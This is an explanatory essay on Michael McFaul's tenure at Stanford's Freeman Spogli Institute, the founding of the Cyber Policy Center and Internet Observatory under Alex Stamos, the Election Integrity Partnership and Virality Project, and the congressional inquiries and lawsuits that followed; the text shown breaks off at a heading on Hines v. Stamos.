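# Michael McFaul and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and Internet Observatory

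## What did McFaul build at the Freeman Spogli Institute, and how was Alex Stamos recruited?

Michael McFaul is an American political scientist who specializes in Russia. From January 2015 to the end of 2025 he directed the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), Stanford University's institute for research and teaching on international affairs. In June 2019 FSI opened the Cyber Policy Center, which works on technology, governance and public policy. One of the center's programs was the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, founded the Observatory and was its first director. Its work on rumors about the 2020 US election and COVID-19 vaccines later led to congressional subpoenas and lawsuits, and the program shrank in 2023 and 2024.

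McFaul grew up in Montana, came to Stanford as a student in 1981, earned a doctorate at Oxford and has taught at Stanford since the mid-1990s. He joined the Obama administration in January 2009, handled Russian and Eurasian affairs at the National Security Council for three years, and then served as ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014. Before going to Washington, he had been deputy director of FSI and had run its Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law.

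When Stanford chose him to direct the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) in late 2014, McFaul said he would use his time in government "to deepen further FSI's impact on policy debates in Washington". He also planned to work more closely with the Hoover Institution, the public policy research center at Stanford where he holds a second fellowship, according to the institute's *Former ambassador, political scientist McFaul to lead FSI*. Both aims are relevant to FSI and Hoover's joint hiring of Stamos, a practitioner.

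### What an FSI director controls

FSI is outside Stanford's schools and departments. It houses several research centers, including the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and runs a master's program in international policy. Stanford's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007) requires the director of an independent institute to be a tenured professor and the institute to report to the university's vice provost and dean of research, so McFaul had a superior in the university administration throughout.

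McFaul's power over appointments varied with the kind of post. Professorships usually belong to departments rather than institutes like FSI, but Stanford can authorize a policy institute to appoint senior fellows and center fellows. The director seems to have had fairly wide discretion over some visiting fellowships. In *2025 Year in Review*, McFaul (2025) wrote that the last holder of one such fellowship "I appointed at FSI" was a former Lithuanian foreign minister.

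The institute grew a lot under him. In his farewell letter in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), McFaul put its revenue at $31.1 million in the academic year 2015 and $60.6 million in 2025. He also reported 18 new senior fellows, endowments for seven senior fellowships and a staff approaching 500. (These are a departing director's own figures, in a letter to friends of the institute, and they cover all of FSI. The cyber programs account for some unstated part of the growth.)

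McFaul's letter also lists three new centers. One of them, the Tech Impact and Policy Center, took over the Cyber Policy Center's work in September 2025. Under Stanford's policy, professors who want to open a new independent unit first consult their department chairs and deans, then send the dean of research a written proposal with a charter, a governance plan and a budget, including a fallback in case expected gifts or grants don't arrive. The dean of research can later close or restructure the unit after a review. The policy has no separate procedure for a center inside an existing institute, though, so it is unclear how much outside approval FSI needed for the Cyber Policy Center.

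### Cyber research before 2018

Stanford had a cyber program before it hired Stamos. From about 2015, Hoover and CISAC jointly built up the Stanford Cyber Policy Program, which was separate from the later Cyber Policy Center. Amy Zegart, the co-director of CISAC, led it with Herbert Lin. They ran policy research, brought together people from government and industry, and taught. Stamos sat on the program's advisory board from the start, so his connection with Stanford began at about the same time as his job at Facebook.

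McFaul was already involved in work on social media and democracy in October 2017, ten months before Stamos arrived, when the Global Digital Policy Incubator launched. The program was set up to work out norms and policies for human rights and democracy online. The invitation to the launch from the Global Digital Policy Incubator (2017) went out in the names of McFaul, the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Larry Diamond, and Eileen Donahoe, the program's executive director. Hillary Clinton was the keynote speaker. McFaul moderated "When Information Becomes the Weapon", a panel on what national security means in a digital setting, and a former president of Estonia was among the speakers. Other panels dealt with free expression and the duties of platforms, and the organizers had invited staff from Facebook and YouTube to speak.

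### The hiring of Alex Stamos

Stamos studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley and co-founded a security consultancy, iSEC Partners. He became Yahoo's chief information security officer in 2014 and moved to Facebook in June 2015. There he was responsible for protecting the company's systems and users' data from attack, and he ran teams that investigated the most serious misuse of the platform, such as child exploitation, terrorism and manipulation by governments.

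Stamos described the Russian case in detail to Frontline in *Alex Stamos* (2018), just as he was starting at Stanford. In the spring of 2016, his team at Facebook noticed hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, using the site to research people connected with the US election, and told the FBI. Later that year, GRU agents created fake accounts to spread material stolen from Democrats, and Facebook acted against those accounts too. The team missed a second campaign by the Internet Research Agency, a private company in St. Petersburg that paid people to pose as Americans online.

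Facebook's security team took most of a year to find the Internet Research Agency. After the 2016 election, the team gave Facebook's executives a report on everything it knew about Russian activity, and Mark Zuckerberg and others told it to measure the whole problem of "fake news". The team wrote software to pick politically divisive posts out of billions of pieces of content. It then searched for accounts that were pushing those posts in concert and tried to identify the people behind each cluster. Most were after advertising money, but a few clusters had no visible way of making a profit and no traceable sponsor. In the summer of 2017, after members of Congress kept asking suspiciously specific questions about Russian advertising, the team ran a similar search over political ads and identified the agency. The team eventually found about 3,000 ads and 80,000 unpaid posts.

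Stamos did not think this was a huge quantity. He put the agency's output at well under 0.1 percent of the news stories around the election, and thought that highly partisan but legitimate media had reached far more people. He was also uneasy about the obvious remedy, and told Frontline that it would be "a really dangerous place to be" if companies began "deciding what is and is not truth". The policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" that his team helped to write at Facebook avoids that question by banning networks of fake accounts whether their posts are true or false.

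The two accounts of why Stamos left Facebook fit together reasonably well. In March 2018 The New York Times reported that he had pushed for fuller disclosure of Russian interference and met resistance from colleagues, according to The Stanford Daily's *Departing from Facebook, Chief Security Officer to teach full-time at Stanford* (2018). The Times also reported that Facebook had handed his daily duties to others in December 2017, according to CBS News's *Facebook chief security officer leaving company to teach at Stanford*. Stamos told congressional staff that a reorganization at the end of 2017 had taken away many of his people and split them between two groups, and that he did not want to be the company's public face on security without a team able to follow through (House Judiciary Committee, *Interview of Alexander Stamos*, 2023). He agreed to stay for most of 2018 to prepare for the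 midterm elections. His answer did not mention the dispute over disclosure, but the Times had also reported the loss of staff and authority he described.

FSI and Hoover jointly announced Stamos's appointment in August 2018. He became an adjunct professor at FSI, a William J. Perry Fellow at CISAC, a visiting scholar at Hoover and a fellow of the Stanford Cyber Initiative, a university-wide program on technology's effects on security, governance and work. He would teach the "Hack Lab" in FSI's master's program, a course on cyber offense and defense for students without technical backgrounds. He had piloted it that spring while still at Facebook.

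As part of his appointment, he also joined a Faculty Working Group on Information Warfare. Its members planned to study how to detect and counter such campaigns, and to present their findings to officials and the public through briefings, congressional testimony and op-eds.

In a one-sentence statement, McFaul cited "unprecedented challenges in digital interference with the democratic process" and called Stamos's experience "a welcome addition to our group of fellows".

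Nobody involved appears to have said publicly who recruited Stamos. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement, *Cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos joins Stanford University as fellow*, quotes McFaul for FSI, Tom Gilligan, then Hoover's director, for Hoover, and Zegart for CISAC. Zegart said Stamos had been "a vital partner" to the cyber program for several years and was now "devoting even more energy to our cyber efforts". Together with the advisory board and the pilot course, her statement makes the program she and Lin ran his likeliest route to Stanford. That is an inference, and McFaul may still have played a decisive part. When congressional staff asked Stamos why he left Facebook, he said the start of the Stanford quarter had set the date, because he wanted to teach his class full time. He named no one at Stanford in that answer. The evidence shows that FSI hired Stamos while McFaul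 was director and that McFaul publicly welcomed him, but it doesn't establish that McFaul recruited him.

### The Observatory and the Cyber Policy Center

Stamos wanted more than a fellowship. In October 2018, two months after leaving Facebook, he gave CISAC's annual Drell Lecture, titled "The Battle for the Soul of the Internet". He told the audience that technology companies "never, ever talk about the downside" of what they build (Stanford News, 2018). In an interview just before the talk, carried by NDTV, he complained that the industry had no process for thinking through trade-offs between security and free expression. NDTV reported that he was about to announce an initiative to create one. The Observatory began work in early 2019, some months before the center that would house it opened.

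Stamos later told the House Judiciary Committee that its purpose was to turn "trust and safety," the industry's term for keeping a service from being used to hurt people, into an academic field. He said that when he was an undergraduate in the late 1990s, universities treated computer security as a fringe interest for odd people, and he thought the study of online abuse was now in the same position. He had child safety and terrorism in mind as well as propaganda.

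The terms *misinformation* and *disinformation* recur throughout what followed. Asked to define them, Stamos read from the report on the Observatory's 2020 election project. Misinformation is false information, whether or not its source knows it is false, though people also use the word for rumors and falsehoods of every kind. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose to achieve an objective, such as a political or financial one. He added that disinformation often starts from a kernel of truth. The difference lies in what the speaker knows and intends, which a reader can seldom tell from a single post.

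The Cyber Policy Center opened on June 6, 2019 with a day-long conference. Its founding co-directors, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor who specializes in elections, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer in the engineering school, gave the opening remarks. McFaul followed with a half-hour session on Putin's intentions and actions in the 2016 election, and the morning focused on a new report by Stanford scholars, *Securing American Elections*, according to the program of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019). McFaul spoke of the need to prevent further interference through legislation and through steps that platforms could take without waiting for it. The center started with four programs and had added two by its second anniversary.

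| Program | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Alex Stamos | Abuse of information technology, mainly social media |
| Program on Democracy and the Internet | Nathaniel Persily, Rob Reich, Francis Fukuyama | Effects of digital technology on democracy |
| Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance | Andrew Grotto | Digital innovation and global competition, including Chinese digital policy |
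| Global Digital Policy Incubator | Eileen Donahoe, Larry Diamond | Norms for human rights and democracy online |
| Program on Platform Regulation (added after the launch) | Daphne Keller | Laws governing internet platforms |
| Social Media Lab (added after the launch) | Jeff Hancock | Psychology of social media, including deception and trust |

So the center gathered up existing work as well as starting new work. The Incubator was already almost two years old.

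In *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), the Stanford Cyber Policy Center thanked 14 financial supporters, without saying how much they gave. They included the Hewlett and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network, the Charles Koch Foundation, the consulting company Cognizant and three federal agencies: the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They supported the center as a whole, so the list doesn't show who funded the Observatory. Stamos testified that the Observatory's only government money was a National Science Foundation grant, and that it came after the 2020 election project and the vaccine project had ended.

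The Observatory's big early donor was Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site craigslist. His foundation gave $5 million in July 2019 to help recruit nearly a dozen people with industry experience. The release, which Craig Newmark Philanthropies reposted as *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time* (2019), quotes only Stamos and Newmark. Stamos promised a new computer science course, "Trust & Safety Engineering", for that fall. Renée DiResta, who studied how malign narratives spread across social networks, became the first research manager. One of the program's first policy goals was to give Congress and the major technology firms recommendations for protecting the 2020 presidential election.

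McFaul's documented role in the center's next few years was mostly as a host. In 2019 he welcomed Marietje Schaake, a departing Dutch member of the European Parliament, as the center's first international policy director, praising her "track record as a policymaker". On April 21, 2022, he helped introduce Barack Obama, who gave the keynote on disinformation and democracy at a symposium the center held with the Obama Foundation.

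After the pandemic delayed its plans to expand, the center became a joint initiative of FSI and Stanford Law School. Persily and Boneh continued to lead it, and the Law School contributed additional support. McFaul said he was "thrilled" and expected the venture to provide "an effective framework for addressing the most pressing cyber policy concerns". By the time congressional staff questioned Stamos in June 2023, the Observatory was a program within this joint center.

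## How did a program concerned with Russian interference come to track rumors spread by Americans?

When the Cyber Policy Center opened, its main concern was Russia. In *Securing American Elections*, the report that the center presented at its opening conference, McFaul (2019) wrote that Russia had "attacked the United States" in 2016 and that Americans still had neither a full account of the attack nor a plan for preventing another. An independent commission had produced both after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Many people wanted a similar commission after 2016, but none was created. Robert Mueller, the special counsel, investigated parts of the Russian campaign, but his job did not include judging the Obama administration's response or recommending policy. McFaul offered the Stanford report as "a partial substitute" for the work of such a commission.

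McFaul edited the report, wrote its preface and co-wrote two of its eight chapters. In the first chapter, he and Bronte Kass argued that Putin originally wanted to discredit American elections, and later saw helping Donald Trump as a way to do it. They thought the theft and publication of Democrats' emails had more impact than anything else the Russians did. They also noted that Trump himself had warned before the vote that it would be rigged.

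McFaul's other chapter, written with Stamos and Andrew Grotto, was about openness in campaigns. They wanted foreign consultants to register with the Federal Election Commission, and candidates to disclose their foreign business interests and their contacts with foreigners. They also warned that fear of foreign influence had led to the Alien and Sedition Acts, the internment of Japanese Americans and McCarthyism. Their recommendations covered candidates and campaigns, not what ordinary people posted online.

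In the preface, McFaul wrote that the country needed a strategy against Russia and also against "other foreign and domestic actors" who tried to disrupt elections. That one phrase shows he had Americans in mind as a possible threat in 2019, although he didn't say there which Americans or what anyone should do about them.

### The report's advice on social media

The report makes 45 recommendations, and the ones closest to the Observatory's later work are in a chapter on disinformation from "state-aligned actors". Stamos, Sergey Sanovich, Grotto and Allison Berke wrote that chapter. McFaul edited it but was not an author.

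They wanted platforms to find disinformation and hacked material faster and remove it before it did harm (recommendation 5.5). But wrongful removals also did harm, so companies should use moderators who knew the local language and context, explain their decisions and offer efficient appeals. The big companies should form an industry body to share methods with smaller ones and, where the law allowed, with government (5.6). They wanted Congress to let platforms exchange data about disinformation accounts in real time and share removed posts with researchers (5.7). Intelligence agencies should quickly declassify technical clues about foreign campaigns and pass them to platforms through a new coordinating body, possibly with outside oversight (5.8). Platforms should also tell users when posts came from automated accounts or contained synthetic video (5.9).

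In Recommendation 5.10, the four authors wrote that Congress had to balance free speech against defending the country from disinformation. They suggested starting with a law to make platforms more open about how they applied their own rules. They correctly predicted that more work against disinformation was "likely to provoke further legal disputes".

The Observatory's 2020 election project resembled this plan in placing an intermediary between officials, researchers and platforms, but it would be a stretch to say it carried out the plan. The project's final report cites McFaul's volume in its first endnote, but only to support the statement that American elections are decentralized.

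### The Election Integrity Partnership

The idea for the Election Integrity Partnership came from four students whom the Observatory had funded for volunteer internships at CISA, the federal agency that helps protect election systems. They noticed that local election officials had nowhere to send voting rumors for assessment. Federal agencies could pursue foreign interference and cyberattacks, but none had authority over false claims that started inside the United States. *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's final report from March 2021, describes this as a gap for outside groups to fill.

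The students took the idea to the Observatory's leaders in early summer 2020. The organizers presented it to CISA on July 9, and the Election Integrity Partnership formally began on July 26, 100 days before the election. Its members were the Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. In describing its team, the partnership named Stamos, Renée DiResta, Elena Cryst and David Thiel as the leaders of Stanford's group and Isabella García-Camargo, a graduate student, as the manager of the whole project, and didn't mention McFaul.

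DiResta has since said that the Observatory set the project up expecting foreign actors to try to discredit the election. Most of the false claims instead came from Trump and his circle, as DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, recalled. The project could follow those claims because its founders had defined its scope by what a post said, whoever had written it. Four kinds of content were in scope:

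- false or misleading information about how to vote;
- content that could scare or deter people from voting;
- encouragement to commit fraud, such as offers to buy votes;
- false or misleading claims that undermined trust in the results.

Attacks on a candidate's character or record were out of scope. Of the tickets, 72 percent concerned claims about the legitimacy of the results, and less than 1 percent involved foreign interference.

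### How a rumor became a ticket

A ticket was a record in the project's tracking software. It might cover one post, a rumor on several platforms or hundreds of web addresses. A typical ticket went through these steps:

1. **Someone reported a rumor.** The partnership's own analysts, many of them students, opened 79 percent of the tickets. Each analyst watched a particular state or community. Another 16 percent came through the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that collects reports from state and local election officials. The rest came from outside groups including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the Democratic National Committee, Common Cause and the NAACP. According to DiResta, the organizers invited the Republican National Committee to send tips too.
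2. **A junior analyst checked it.** The analyst saved a copy, decided whether it was in scope, looked for a fact-check by someone else and rated its severity.
3. **A senior analyst investigated.** This meant tracing where the claim had started, how far it had spread and whether there were signs of coordination or foreign involvement.
4. **A manager decided what to do.** The choices included watching the rumor for longer, asking election officials about it, publishing an analysis and telling a platform. The partnership's rule was to tell a platform only if a post seemed to break that platform's published policies.
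5. **The platform made its own decision.** Its staff could leave the post alone, label it or take it down.

One ticket from October 13, 2020 began with a civic group's tip about a Facebook post whose well-meant advice about marks on ballots was wrong for some places. A junior analyst found people were copying the same text onto other platforms. A senior analyst then alerted Facebook and Twitter, and a manager told the Center for Internet Security so it could warn election officials. The team kept the ticket open until both platforms had replied.

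Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42 percent of the tickets. Some rumors were too obscure to have attracted fact-checkers, and others were impossible to verify. Some posts exaggerated the significance of a real event, such as the discovery of some discarded ballots. For these, the analysts had to judge whether the framing was misleading, which is harder than checking a fact.

### What the numbers count

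People who argue about the partnership often quote very different figures for its size. They are mostly counting different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 859 million | Election-related tweets in the partnership's research database |
| 21.9 million | Tweets and retweets that researchers later matched to 153 rumors |
| 4,832 | Web addresses from tickets that the partnership checked for action by platforms |
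| 2,890 | Tweet addresses that the partnership identified as possible violations of Twitter's rules |
| 639 | Tickets within the project's scope |

The figure of about 22 million comes from research that began after the live monitoring ended on November 30, 2020. The researchers wanted to know how far the main rumors had spread on Twitter, so they searched their database for related tweets. About two-thirds of the matches came from keyword searches. The matches include tweets that no analyst had reported to anyone, and some that debunked the rumors.

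*Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, a fact sheet that the Stanford Internet Observatory published in response to its critics, gives the smaller number. The 2,890 addresses come to about one for every 7,600 of the 21.9 million tweets. That ratio makes the flagging look smaller than it was, because a single tweet can have thousands of retweets. The tweets that analysts logged in tickets, together with the retweets, quotations and replies that the researchers matched to them, came to 5.9 million. But the partnership did not necessarily send every address in a ticket to Twitter.

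On December 7, 2020, the partnership ran a program that visited the 4,832 addresses on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to check what the platforms had done. It found no visible action on 65 percent of the posts. Platforms had labeled 21 percent and put 1 percent behind a warning, and 13 percent (about 630 posts) were gone.

That figure only approximates how often the platforms acted. Users had probably deleted some of the missing posts themselves, which would make it too high. The program also couldn't detect posts that a platform had quietly shown to fewer people, which would make it too low. Nor do the data show how many posts the platforms would have acted on without a tip. The platforms replied much more often, from 76 percent of tickets for Facebook to 90 percent for TikTok, but a reply only meant that someone was looking into the matter.

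### The Virality Project

The Virality Project used a similar method to track rumors about COVID-19 vaccines. The four original groups worked with two New York University centers and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, part of the nonprofit National Conference on Citizenship. They covered claims about the vaccines' safety, effectiveness and distribution, as well as conspiracy theories, but left out wider arguments about masks and lockdowns. The work lasted seven months, mostly in 2021.

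The Virality Project's main product was a weekly briefing on what people were saying about vaccines. It produced 31 briefings, and recipients included 88 public health partners in 34 organizations, according to the project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022). Six companies also took part in its ticket system: Facebook, Twitter, Google, TikTok, Medium and Pinterest. The project contacted platforms in about 19 percent of cases, according to DiResta's *Virality Project — March 17, 2021 Email Exchange with Twitter* (2026).

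Vaccines were a harder subject than voting procedures. Election officials can usually say when the polls close, but scientists were still learning about the vaccines, and the Virality Project's researchers acknowledged that during the pandemic it was often unclear what was true. They also tracked arguments about "medical freedom", which are partly political opinions. They were closer to the federal government than the election team had been. The project described "strong ties" with several agencies, especially the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and recommended that the government set up a center on misinformation inside CISA.

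### The Observatory's other research

The Observatory did a lot of work unrelated to American voters or vaccines. It studied covert and open influence campaigns by foreign governments, including Chinese state media's efforts in early 2020 to play down the coronavirus and praise Beijing's handling of it. It also studied child safety, platforms' policies on self-harm and technologies that protect privacy. In December 2023 Thiel reported finding suspected child abuse images through a large public dataset that developers had used to train AI image generators. The Observatory didn't exist until 2019, so Wikipedia was wrong to credit it with exposing Russia's support for Trump in 2016.

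### Did the government create or direct the partnership?

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, alleges that CISA and the State Department's Global Engagement Center created the partnership, which then pressured platforms to censor posts. The partnership says that students had the idea and that the Observatory's leaders built the coalition "in consultation with CISA and other stakeholders". The Stanford Internet Observatory also denied in its fact sheet that CISA had asked the partnership to get tweets removed.

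The project did have links with CISA. The four students had been interns there, and CISA heard the plan before the launch. ADN America pointed out that the Center for Internet Security, the source of 16 percent of the tickets, received money from CISA's parent department. Most of the center's reports came from election officials, though. According to PolitiFact, the partnership later said that nobody from CISA had sent it examples of misinformation. But a Maine Wire article on a House report described CISA's director, Chris Krebs, contacting Stamos in September 2020 about posts claiming that ballots had been found in a dumpster in Sonoma, California. The posts disappeared an hour after someone opened a ticket, though the timing doesn't prove that Krebs's message caused the removal. If that account is accurate, the partnership's denial was either too broad or true only of its formal ticket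 system. This is decent evidence that CISA advised the project and was in contact with its leaders, but not that CISA created or ran it.

The State Department's role is easier to measure because a House committee released the tickets. The department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, submitted 15. By DiResta's count, 13 of them named a specific foreign outlet or proxy, and the partnership raised nine with technology companies.

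The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, published documents that she said showed the center using the partnership to censor Americans. She focused on a ticket about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees, and cited nearly half a million related tweets. DiResta replied that this number came from the later study of how far rumors had spread and was not a count of suppressed tweets. The State Department analyst who filed the ticket had written that the possible involvement of Americans prevented any further investigation. That supports DiResta's view that the analyst knew the limits of the job, but the analyst still passed a largely domestic story to the partnership.

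### Did it single out conservatives?

The House report accused the partnership of "routinely" flagging conservative content, even when it was accurate. RealClearInvestigations (2023) obtained data on nearly 400 tickets and argued that they focused mainly on the right. The Observatory answered that it had chosen posts by their content and had reported posts by progressive groups too. It also said that accounts backing Trump's claims about the election had made more false statements. PolitiFact found no evidence that the partnership had set out to censor conservatives.

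Nobody disputes that the results were lopsided. Influential right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets in the rumors the partnership studied on Twitter, while influential left-leaning accounts received 1.9 million. All 21 of the most prominent repeat spreaders were on the right. Left-leaning accounts started or spread some false stories, including one suggesting that the postmaster general was hiding Biden ballots in Miami, but often they were sharing corrections instead.

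These figures can't fully rule out bias, because they cover only rumors that the partnership's analysts and partners picked out. The partnership acknowledged that its data reflected the biases of the people who could open tickets. But its scope seems to explain the imbalance better than a plan to target Republicans does. A project that tracks claims that an election was stolen will mostly find them among supporters of the losing side, and in 2020 the losing candidate was making the claim himself.

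The critics have a stronger point about accuracy. The partnership defined misinformation to include misleading and exaggerated claims as well as false ones, and its coders found an exaggerated issue in 49 percent of tickets. Some of the posts it tracked therefore probably contained accurate facts. The disagreement is over whether researchers should report a post to a platform because of the impression it gives.

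### Did the Virality Project want true stories suppressed?

This charge comes mainly from the journalist Matt Taibbi, who published some of Twitter's internal documents after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 he quoted part of an email that the Virality Project had sent to Twitter two years earlier. He presented it as evidence that the project wanted Twitter to treat true stories as misinformation if they might put people off vaccines.

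DiResta, who had helped to lead the project, published the full text in 2026. In it, a student researcher asked which kinds of content Twitter "would like to be tagged on going forward", and listed five. Only "standard vaccine misinformation" was in bold, which meant that Twitter was already receiving it. "True content which might promote vaccine hesitancy" was a separate item, and its examples included a school district that closed after many of its staff had side effects from the vaccine.

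Twitter replied the next day. It asked for two of the other categories (posts by known repeat offenders and notable content from other platforms) but did not take up the offer of true stories. So Taibbi was wrong to read the email as a demand for censorship and to merge the true stories with the standard misinformation. But the full text is still awkward for the project, because its researcher had offered to send true accounts of side effects to a company that used such reports partly to find violations of its rules. In the same reply, Twitter listed themes from the weekly briefings that it wanted to "track and address", including campaigns against vaccine passports.

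## What did Congress and the lawsuits allege, and how did McFaul, the institute and Stanford answer?

Congress began asking Stanford about the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project in March 2023. The day after a House hearing on Twitter's internal documents, Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Stanford, the University of Washington, Clemson University and the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. He asked for their correspondence with the federal government and social media companies about content moderation, going back to January 2015. According to ProPublica, which obtained one of the letters, he suspected such groups of helping a "censorship regime" by advising on misinformation.

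### The subpoena and the tickets

Jordan was not satisfied with what Stanford provided voluntarily, and on April 12 he subpoenaed the Observatory. He gave it until April 28 to hand over, among other things, all its communications with any company about "the accuracy or truth of content".

Stanford handed over its researchers' correspondence with officials and the big platforms but withheld the Jira tickets. According to a June 1 letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2023) to Stanford's outside lawyer, John Bellinger, he told committee staff on May 15 that the university had the tickets but would not produce them because they concerned only a research project by Stanford students. Stanford gave The Washington Post a narrower explanation, saying that it had left out internal records and that students had filed some of them. This explanation also appeared in the Anchorage Daily News' *These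 academics studied falsehoods spread by Trump. Now Republicans are pressuring them* (2023).

Jordan had the stronger argument. Students opened many of the tickets, but election officials and a State Department office submitted others. The partnership passed some tickets on to platforms such as Facebook, and these could include student research.

He had weaker evidence for his claim that companies had moderated content because of the tickets. He cited how often the big platforms replied to tickets, but a reply didn't mean that they had acted on the post. He gave Stanford until 5 p.m. on June 14 to produce everything, and warned that the committee might otherwise use "one or more enforcement mechanisms".

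Stamos gave the House Judiciary Committee a transcribed interview on June 23. In his opening statement, he said he was glad to have the chance to "address misperceptions" about the Observatory's role in the two projects, according to the transcript. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election 'censorship' group* later accused him of playing down the role of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

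The House Judiciary Committee's staff published their interim report on November 6, 2023. The committee also released the ticket data, so Stanford had either agreed to hand over the tickets or failed to keep them from the committee. The main allegation was that CISA and the State Department's Global Engagement Center had coordinated with Stanford and others to create the partnership in order to censor Americans, according to the committee's summary, reprinted in the Highland County Press' *New report details how Feds partnered with universities to censor Americans' speech*.

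The committee's best evidence for this was probably a July 2020 email, reported by The Maine Wire, in which a member of the partnership wrote that the group was created "at the request of DHS/CISA" and was in weekly contact with them. The partnership gives a different account, crediting the idea to students and describing CISA as one of several bodies it consulted. The two accounts could both be roughly true if the students had the idea and CISA then urged the organizers to go ahead. Or the writer may have been describing CISA's support loosely. Either way, the email suggests a larger role for CISA than "in consultation with" does, though it doesn't show that the agency chose which posts to report.

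### Was Congress entitled to ask?

There is a reasonable case for the inquiry. If officials had been using outside researchers to get lawful speech removed, some of the evidence would be in the researchers' files, and Congress could hardly judge the matter from the agencies' files alone. Congress also has fairly broad, though limited, power to subpoena private parties when it is considering legislation, as Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks* noted. The tickets also turned out to be useful to DiResta, who now cites them in her defense because they let outsiders check who sent in a rumor and what the partnership did with it.

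Among those who objected to the subpoena was the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization that has also called government attempts to label misinformation a "nightmare" for free speech. In its *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying 'misinformation'*, FIRE accepted that Congress might have the authority to demand information. But the Observatory studied the abuse of online services, including how rumors become misleading narratives, so a demand for everything it had told companies about the truth of content covered a large part of its scholarship. FIRE relied on *Sweezy v. New Hampshire*, a 1957 case in which the Supreme Court warned against government intrusion into academic work. It asked the committee to withdraw the subpoena and find another way to conduct its oversight.

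Jameel Jaffer, executive director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, said that studying online speech and sharing the conclusions with platforms was "indisputably protected by the First Amendment", and accused the committee of intimidating researchers. Alex Abdo, the Knight Institute's litigation director, wanted Congress to give such researchers new legal protections.

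FIRE objects mainly to the subpoena's breadth, and it seems right about that. A request limited to contacts with federal officials and to tickets that officials had submitted or platforms had received would have covered most of what the committee said it was investigating. The inquiry had already affected research by then. After Jordan's first letter, Stanford's lawyers told researchers to think harder about what they put in emails. Jeff Hancock, the Observatory's faculty director, told the Post he had become more careful when writing to colleagues.

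### The lawsuits

The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private university can ask Facebook to take down a post, and Facebook can agree, without violating it. The people who sued therefore had to connect the researchers with federal officials. They argued that officials had pushed platforms to suppress lawful speech and that Stanford's projects had helped them do it.

| Case | Who sued whom | Outcome |
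|---|---|---|
| *Murthy v. Missouri* | Missouri, Jill Hines, Jim Hoft and others sued federal officials and agencies | The Supreme Court found no standing in June 2024 |
| *Hines v. Stamos* | Hines and Hoft sued Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and others involved in the two projects | A Louisiana judge dismissed it in July 2026, and Hines lost her appeal in November |
| *Dressen v. Flaherty* | People who say COVID-19 vaccines injured them sued federal officials and Stanford | A Texas court dismissed it, and the plaintiffs appealed |
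| Wayne Allyn Root's suit | Root, a broadcaster, sued Stanford, Meta, TikTok and others | Root withdrew it in January 2026 |

Press reports usually count three lawsuits against Stanford. The first two are *Hines* and *Dressen*, and the third is probably Root's. Root claimed the Biden administration had worked with Stanford to track influencers who spread misinformation about vaccines, and that social media companies had colluded with Stanford to suppress his speech. He dropped the case without prejudice, so he can bring it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026).

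### Standing, and why it decided *Murthy*

The other three cases all depended on standing. To have standing, a plaintiff has to show an actual injury, trace it to something the defendant did, and show that a ruling would probably remedy it. Tracing the injury is difficult when somebody else directly caused it. In these cases Facebook removed the posts, and it had its own rules. A plaintiff who sues an official or a researcher instead of Facebook has to show that this person affected what Facebook did.

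*Murthy* began in Louisiana as *Missouri v. Biden*. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty issued an injunction that restricted much of the federal government's contact with social media companies. He wrote in his opinion that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". The Observatory was not a defendant, but one clause of the injunction barred the federal defendants from working with it, the Election Integrity Partnership or the Virality Project. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, struck out that clause and narrowed the rest. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Uses Biden Social Media Case To Slap Down 5th Circuit* reported that the narrowed injunction still barred a wide range of officials from pressuring the companies.

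The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in June 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". Platforms had been moderating false claims under their own policies for years, so the removal of a post was not enough to show that an official had caused it. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which controls future conduct, they also needed to show that officials were likely to cause them new injuries soon. Past removals could help support that prediction but were not enough on their own.

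In *Murthy*, the majority never decided whether officials had put unlawful pressure on the platforms, as the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning*. ("Jawboning" is informal government pressure on a private company.) So the Court did not clear the officials, and it made no ruling for or against the Observatory. Headlines such as NPR's *Supreme Court allows White House to request removal of misinformation* describe only the ruling's practical effect. *Murthy* mattered to Stanford because the lower courts then applied the same test for standing to the suits against the university.

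### *Hines v. Stamos*

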